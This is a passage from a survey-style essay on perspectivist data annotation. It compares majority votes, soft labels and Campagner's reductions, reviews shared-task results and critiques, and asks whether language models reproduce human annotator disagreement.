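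Between 2021 and 2023 the authors dropped the spectrum and a table that sorted existing methods into weak and strong. The table had listed copying examples as a weak method, but the 2023 text presents it as the easiest strong one. The authors also replaced a general warning about majority voting with advice to interpret "majority" flexibly. For instance, a researcher could find groups of raters who agree with one another on particular parts of a dataset and use the majority view within such a group. Akhtar, Basile and Patti had done something similar with tweets, but they divided the raters once for the whole dataset.

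### What each side contributed

Several parts of the proposal can be traced to medical research. Basile and colleagues credit the term "diamond standard", and the idea of reduction as a separate step, to a 2021 article by Campagner, Cabitza and others on labels from multiple raters. They cite Cabitza and Campagner's studies for the number of raters and the use of confidence ratings. The reporting rules come from an editorial on medical informatics by the same two researchers.

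The AAAI version's call to replace the gold standard came from Turin, in places almost word for word. In his 2020 paper, Basile called for a paradigm shift away from "monolithic, majority-aggregated gold standards", and the AAAI version repeats the phrase with one word added. Its claim that separate labels can improve predictions is based partly on the 2020 hate-speech experiment.

The practice of keeping separate labels has no single source. Akhtar and colleagues needed them for their groups, and Campagner and Cabitza kept them to study reliability. Neither the 2020 hate-speech paper nor Basile's paper of that year cites Cabitza or Campagner, so the two lines of work were similar by then, but there is no sign that the medical work had influenced the Turin group. Concern for minority voices is clearer in the Turin papers, because the researchers there wanted models to reflect the people targeted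 by hate speech. But where the joint proposal mentions giving voice to minorities, it cites a 2012 work by Noble and neither group's papers.

The proposal's later influence is easier to document. Fleisig and colleagues took the name "perspectivist turn" from the preprint, which they also cite for causes of disagreement such as task complexity and rater proficiency. These causes matter as much in labeling knee scans as in labeling tweets.

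### A criticism from inside the workshops

Language researchers have discussed perspectivism since 2022 at NLPerspectives, a workshop series on perspectivist approaches to natural language processing (NLP). The second workshop took place in Kraków in 2023, the third in Turin in May 2024 and the fourth in Suzhou, China, in November 2025. The themes include collecting separate labels, modelling viewpoints and evaluating the models. The seven editors of the 2024 proceedings included Basile but not Campagner or Cabitza. Medical labels have been less prominent in this community than in the joint proposal.

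Valette (2024) criticizes the whole approach in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, a paper in the 2024 proceedings. Valette welcomes the attention to interpretation but objects that perspectivists confuse truth with sincerity, since a rater can honestly report an impression that is incorrect. If sincerity is what counts, Valette adds, researchers should also ask whether the rater was tired, hungry or worried, because a psychologist might find that as relevant as culture or expertise.

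The objection is stronger against the joint proposal than against Basile's narrow proposition. A person's sincere answer is about the best evidence of whether a tweet offends them, but a radiologist can sincerely believe that a torn ligament is intact. Although Valette was writing about language, extending perspectivism to medicine made the distinction more important.

Valette also criticises raters' working conditions. Labelling is often repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and it can expose people to a stream of hateful messages. The *Manifesto* condemns the loss of raters' opinions but not these conditions, and mentions pay only in a footnote. Publishing every label does nothing to improve the conditions, which may even create some of the variation that perspectivists value, because an exhausted rater will give different answers from a rested one. The joint proposal includes a request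 for researchers to report pay and, in critical fields such as medicine, working conditions. That would help others judge the labels, but it is much weaker than a demand for better treatment.

Valette would rather have researchers carefully build and analyse collections of texts than pay people to label fragments. They could collect all the tweets of a known habitual hater, or use reviews that already include the writer's own rating. But someone must still decide who counts as a habitual hater, and such a person presumably also writes tweets that aren't hateful.

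### What if the dissenter is simply wrong?

The most serious difficulty for strong perspectivism is that keeping every label also keeps the mistakes, including those made by tired raters. A model trained on ten "abnormal" and three "normal" labels learns the same proportions whether the three raters who chose "normal" saw something real or missed a tear.

Part of the reply is that recording a label doesn't commit anyone to trusting it. A researcher can merge separate labels later, but can't recover them from a majority vote. This is a good defence of non-aggregated datasets, but it doesn't help a developer decide which labels to train on.

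Fleisig and colleagues point to quality checks that don't penalise disagreement itself. Researchers can mix in control examples so clear that no reasonable person would dispute them, measure how long raters take, or check whether a rater's answers to related questions are consistent. These checks work best against carelessness. Someone clicking at random would have about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten clear yes-or-no controls. But a careful rater who misreads difficult scans would pass them all, because the controls are easy by design.

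Looking for dissenters who agree with one another has a similar limit. Random mistakes rarely coincide, so a minority whose members agree across many examples probably isn't just careless. But large majorities of the radiologists made the same mistakes. Annotators can agree because they share a viewpoint or because they share an error, and it isn't always possible to tell which from the labels alone.

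Basile and colleagues admit that some divergent labels may come from error, inattention or negligence. They suggest that a model could at least learn typical human errors and warn users where those errors are likely. They list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem, and ask for a theory of when the two can be separated at all.

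## Do models learn better when disagreement is kept?

A developer who keeps all the raters' labels still has to train a model on them, and most training methods take one target per example. A common solution is the soft label, a target that gives each possible label a share. For the forum comment that three raters called hateful and two didn't, the soft label is 60% "hateful" and 40% "not hateful".

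Models that answer in probabilities usually learn by minimising cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ p(label) × ln q(label)

Here p is the target's share for a label and q is the probability the model gives it. Suppose one model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. Against the majority label, where p is 1 for "hateful", the first model has the lower loss (0.11 versus 0.51). Against the soft label, where p is 0.6, the second model has the lower loss (0.67 versus 0.98). Training on the soft label therefore moves a model's probability towards 0.6, whereas training on the majority label moves it towards 1 even though the raters were nearly split.

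The soft-label loss also equals the average loss over five copies of the comment, three labelled "hateful" and two labelled "not hateful". Copying examples, the easiest form of strong perspectivism, is therefore almost the same method as training on soft labels, and neither shows the model who cast which vote.

### Soft labels against majority votes

In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) tested soft labels on three tasks. Alexandra Uma and Massimo Poesio, then at Queen Mary University of London, and their co-authors extended the comparison to six tasks and 17 training methods in a survey, *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021). The table gives some of the survey's results. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that match an expert label. Cross-entropy measures how far the model's predictions are from the raters' soft labels,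 so lower is better.

| Task | Labels per example | Accuracy: majority | Accuracy: soft | Accuracy: expert | Cross-entropy: majority | Cross-entropy: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 5 or more | 78.1 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 2.58 | 1.36 |
| Whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned | 7 | 90.7 | 92.9 | none | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Medical relations in sentences | 15 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 84.9 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
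| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Scenes in photographs (LabelMe) | 2.5 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 97.2 | 3.07 | 1.64 |
| Objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 65.6 | 2.63 | 1.11 |

Soft labels beat majority votes on every task, but the gain in accuracy was often tiny. Training on expert labels gave much better accuracy on three tasks. Soft labels beat expert labels only on CIFAR-10H, which had about 51 labels per image from raters who were right 95% of the time. In their survey, Uma and colleagues conclude that soft labels work best with many labels per example from good raters. On the three yes-or-no tasks, soft labels did no better than the best methods for merging votes into one label. Uma and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model may do better to "take a stand" when there are only two options.

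The gains in cross-entropy look far more impressive, but much of the improvement could come from soft labels making a model less confident in general, without teaching it which images people disagree about. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the majority-trained models were far too confident. On the two image tasks, they scored worse than a model that always gives every category the same probability, which would get 2.08 for LabelMe's eight categories and 2.30 for CIFAR-10H's ten. The 2020 study did not try the obvious check of lowering a majority-trained model's confidence.

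The survey measured the correlation between how unsure the model was about each example and how divided the raters were. Soft labels raised it from 0.52 to 0.67 for parts of speech, from 0.15 to 0.39 for LabelMe and from 0.13 to 0.22 for CIFAR-10H. So the models learned something about where people disagree, though not much for CIFAR-10H. On the sentence task there was almost no correlation, and a model that answered 50% every time would have had a better cross-entropy (0.69) than the soft-label model.

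A soft label can preserve a correct answer that most raters missed. One CIFAR-10H photograph shows a deer, but 33 raters called it a dog, 13 a deer and four a horse. A majority vote teaches the model "dog", while the soft label gives "deer" a probability of 26%.

With few raters, the right answer may get no votes, as it did for 11% of the examples in the parts-of-speech and LabelMe data. Uma and colleagues therefore also tried softmax, a formula that exaggerates the lead of the most popular label but leaves a small share for labels nobody chose. It turns a 3–2 vote into 73% and 27%. Softmax raised accuracy by about one point on those two datasets and lowered it by about one point on CIFAR-10H.

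Discarding contested examples, as some weak perspectivists might, usually made models worse. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, it cut accuracy in the survey from 78% to 72% for part-of-speech tagging and from 91% to 69% on the second task. It helped only on LabelMe. Training one model with two outputs, one for the expert label and one for the soft label, was a better use of disagreement. This raised part-of-speech accuracy from 89.1% to 90.1%, but on CIFAR-10H it was three points worse than training on expert labels alone.

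The expert label isn't always better than the raters' labels. For one LabelMe photograph, the expert label is "inside city", but two of the three raters chose "tall building", which is also true. A model's 97% accuracy on this dataset therefore partly reflects how well it has learned which of two reasonable descriptions the experts prefer.

### Campagner's three reductions

Medical researchers can rarely get 51 labels per case. In *Ground truthing from multi-rater labeling with three-way decision and possibility theory* (2021), Campagner, Ciucci and colleagues looked for better ways to use about ten raters and proposed reductions based on three theories of uncertainty. The article later became part of Campagner's doctoral thesis.

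The probabilistic reduction is the ordinary soft label. The possibilistic reduction divides each label's votes by the votes for the most popular label, which gives "hateful" a possibility of 1 and "not hateful" 2/3. These numbers are upper limits on probability and needn't add up to 1. Since "not hateful" has a probability of at most 2/3, the probability of "hateful" is between 1/3 and 1.

The three-way reduction accepts a label if enough raters chose it and otherwise keeps a set of candidate labels. In the article's example with five raters, a label needs four votes to be accepted and two to stay in the set. A 3–2 vote therefore produces the set {hateful, not hateful}.

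| Reduction | Result for the 3–2 vote | Weights used in training | Vote patterns with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | hateful | 100% / 0% | 16 of 32 |
| Probabilistic | 60% and 40% | 60% / 40% | 10 of 32 |
| Possibilistic | 1 and 2/3 | 67% / 33% | 10 of 32 |
| Three-way | {hateful, not hateful} | 50% / 50% | 20 of 32 |

The last column shows how much information each reduction discards. Five raters can vote in 32 ways, and ten of those produce three votes for "hateful" and two against. On a close vote, the three-way reduction discards more than a majority vote does, because it doesn't show which side was ahead. Unlike the diamond standard, none of the four reductions records who cast each vote.

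A set of possible labels is a weaker claim than a distribution. The set {horse, pony} means only that the animal is one of the two. A 50/50 distribution adds that they are equally likely, or that raters chose them equally often. The difference can matter in training, because a learner can treat a set optimistically and count only the loss for the candidate that best fits the model's prediction. A model that gives "hateful" a probability of 0.9 then has a loss of 0.11 on {hateful, not hateful}, and so does one that gives it 0.1. Both would have a loss of 1.20 against a 50/50 soft label.

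Campagner and colleagues average the loss over the candidate labels instead of taking the optimistic approach, because raters can leave the right label out of the set. Averaging treats the set as an even distribution, which removes most of the difference between a set and a distribution. They also studied only yes-or-no questions, where a set containing both answers rules nothing out. Sets would be more useful with many labels, or where the model may also decline to answer, as in *The three-way-in and three-way-out framework* (Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci, 2020).

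They propose two learning algorithms. The first draws one label for each example according to its weights, trains a model on the result, repeats this many times and combines the models' predictions by voting. The second trains on a weighted combination of the scores a model gives to the candidate labels. The experiments used the first algorithm with random forests (groups of decision trees).

Only one of the six datasets had labels from several real raters. For that dataset, 11 people looked for tumour cells in blood, using 617 microscope images. For public datasets on breast cancer and diabetes, the team simulated 11 raters with decision trees. Three artificial datasets had 21 simulated raters each. Of these raters, 10%, 25% or 50% guessed at random, and the rest were right about 95% of the time.

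With nine raters, accuracy on the tumour images was 87% for majority labels and 91% for both the three-way and possibilistic reductions. On the other datasets, these two reductions gained between one and ten points with the largest panels. The team found no significant difference between the new reductions. They also tested a hybrid that accepts large majorities and estimates probabilities for the rest. They did not test the plain probabilistic reduction, so the results don't show whether the possibilistic or three-way reduction is better than an ordinary soft label.

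Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. For the tumour images, the team tested only on those where all 11 raters agreed, so the gain doesn't measure accuracy on disputed images. The team also trained a single random forest on the majority labels but used a group of forests for the other reductions, and it partly attributes the better results to the grouping.

The biggest gain, from 61% to 71%, is the hardest to believe. It comes from the artificial data in which half of the raters guess. If the guesses are independent, as the article describes, the majority of 19 such raters should still be correct on about 99% of examples, so a better reduction could improve very little. The article also reports an agreement (alpha) of −0.35, but under the standard formula, alpha can't fall below about −0.05 with 21 raters and two labels. Either the simulation or the calculations must differ from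 the description.

### Competitions in learning from disagreement

Different teams' results are hard to compare when each team chooses its own data and metrics. Since 2021, researchers have therefore run shared tasks, competitions in which teams train on the same data and submit predictions for a hidden test set. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) introduced the first in *SemEval-2021 Task 12*. It included six datasets of text and images, and predictions were scored with both F1 and cross-entropy. More than 100 groups downloaded the data, but very few submitted predictions.

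*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, which turned to more subjective judgements and made cross-entropy the main score. The four datasets were the Turin group's Brexit tweets, Arabic tweets labelled for sexism, conversations labelled for abuse of chatbots, and 10,753 English tweets labelled for offensiveness. Five raters labelled each of the English tweets and split 3–2 on nearly 30% of them, including one suggesting that Germans are the worst tourists.

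Thirty teams took part. The overall winner's cross-entropy on the offensiveness data was 0.47, where lower is better. Even predicting the exact split of votes gives a loss above zero when annotators disagree (0.67 for a 3–2 vote). Based on the published shares of unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 votes, perfect predictions would average about 0.34, while answering 50% every time would score 0.69. The winner's score was therefore closer to perfect than to uninformative, but still well above the best possible score.

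A distribution can also hide an important pattern, such as which group gave which label. In the Brexit data, the soft label is 50/50 for every tweet on which the two groups of raters split completely, but in each case the Muslim immigrants saw hate and the control group didn't.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, therefore added a second task for the third edition, in which models predict each rater's label. A model can predict the distribution of labels correctly and still do badly on this task. Suppose a model predicts that raters 1, 2 and 3 out of five will call a comment hateful, but raters 3, 4 and 5 do. It has predicted the 60/40 split correctly but given four of the five raters the wrong label.

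The organisers, who included Basile, also replaced cross-entropy. For labels without an order, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. Predicting 90/10 for a 60/40 split gives an error of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the predicted shares would have to move to match the actual ones, so mistaking a 1 for a 6 counts as a larger error than mistaking it for a 2. Predictions for individual raters are scored by the share of labels predicted wrongly or, for ratings on a scale, by the average distance as a fraction of the scale.

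The table compares the best team in each category with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, and the distribution scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Distribution: baseline | Distribution: best | Each rater: baseline | Each rater: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 7,036 replies | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Irony in nine languages, 18,778 exchanges | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
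| Paraphrases, 500 question pairs | 3.23 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Inference, 500 sentence pairs | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

On irony, the winning team beat the baseline only slightly, predicting individual answers correctly 71% of the time against 68%, and no other team was significantly better than the baseline. Results were much better on the two small datasets, but each had only four raters, and the leading systems also used the raters' written explanations, which may partly give the answers away.

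The three best teams all predicted individual labels first and then combined them into distributions. This suggests that modelling individual raters can help predict the overall split, even for a developer who doesn't need to know how each rater voted. But every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system can predict the views of someone new, which most applications would need.

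### Do large language models disagree as people do?

The top two teams in 2025 used large language models. The winners trained theirs on more than 40 other datasets rich in disagreement, then gave it as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit. The runners-up, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), used a simpler method, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, that gave the model ten of each rater's earlier labels as examples. The winners found that earlier labels helped a great deal and demographic details hardly at all. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from adding nationality and ethnicity. A person's past answers probably predict their next one better than the groups they belong to do, at least when there are enough past answers.

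Without such examples, a developer can get a distribution of answers from a language model by asking it the same question many times or reading off the probability of each possible answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which this worked poorly for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It objects that the earlier researchers never told the models to consider that people might disagree.

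More recent evidence suggests that the texts people find difficult are also difficult for language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the studies where the coders were fairly reliable, average agreement between a model and a coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. This suggests that many apparent model errors reflect ambiguity in the text or the instructions. It doesn't show that models reproduce how people split on a text, since a model could choose one side of every ambiguous case with complete confidence.

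*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that language models capture emotion labels but not the uncertainty about them. A developer who replaced five raters with one language model might therefore get a reasonable majority label but lose the disagreement among the raters.

### What does a better score mean?

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues object that researchers still mostly test models against a single ground truth. But without a single ground truth, it isn't obvious what makes one model better than another.

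One way to define a better model is as one that predicts people's judgments more accurately. There may be no single correct answer to whether a comment is hateful, but the model can still be scored meaningfully because we know how many raters called it hateful. However, the score supports a narrower claim. Correctly predicting a 60/40 split doesn't show that a moderator should delete the comment, and other raters might have split differently.

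Five people's votes are a noisy target, even when the population they come from is fixed. If the population is evenly divided on a comment, five random members will still vote 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time. Under cross-entropy, this noise averages out over many examples, and the best strategy is to predict the population's true split. That isn't so under the Manhattan distance, which is awkward in a competition meant to stop small minorities from disappearing. If 10% of people find a comment offensive, a panel of five will contain no such person 59% of the time, so a model gets a better average score by predicting 0% than 10%.

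The choice of score can also affect which method ranks best. In Uma and colleagues' survey, one method came first on CIFAR-10H by one measure of distance between distributions and second to last by cross-entropy. Uma and colleagues found no measure clearly better than the rest and suggest using cross-entropy until researchers agree on one. They also recommend reporting accuracy alongside it, except for highly subjective tasks. When the two scores favour different models, the developer still has to decide which matters.

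In its work on tumour cells, Campagner's team tested only on examples where the raters agreed. This avoids much of the dispute about what is correct, but it also leaves out the disagreements that perspectivism is about.

A prediction of a single rater's label has a clearer meaning, since it is a guess at what that person would say. But the model needs earlier labels from the person, and it gets credit for predicting their slips as well as their opinions. Raters who contradict themselves, as the Milan students often did when rating faces, also limit how accurate any model can be.

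None of these scores distinguishes a viewpoint from a shared mistake. A model that exactly reproduced the 13 radiologists' votes on the knee scans would get perfect scores for predicting both the distribution and each rater, while repeating all the mistakes they shared.
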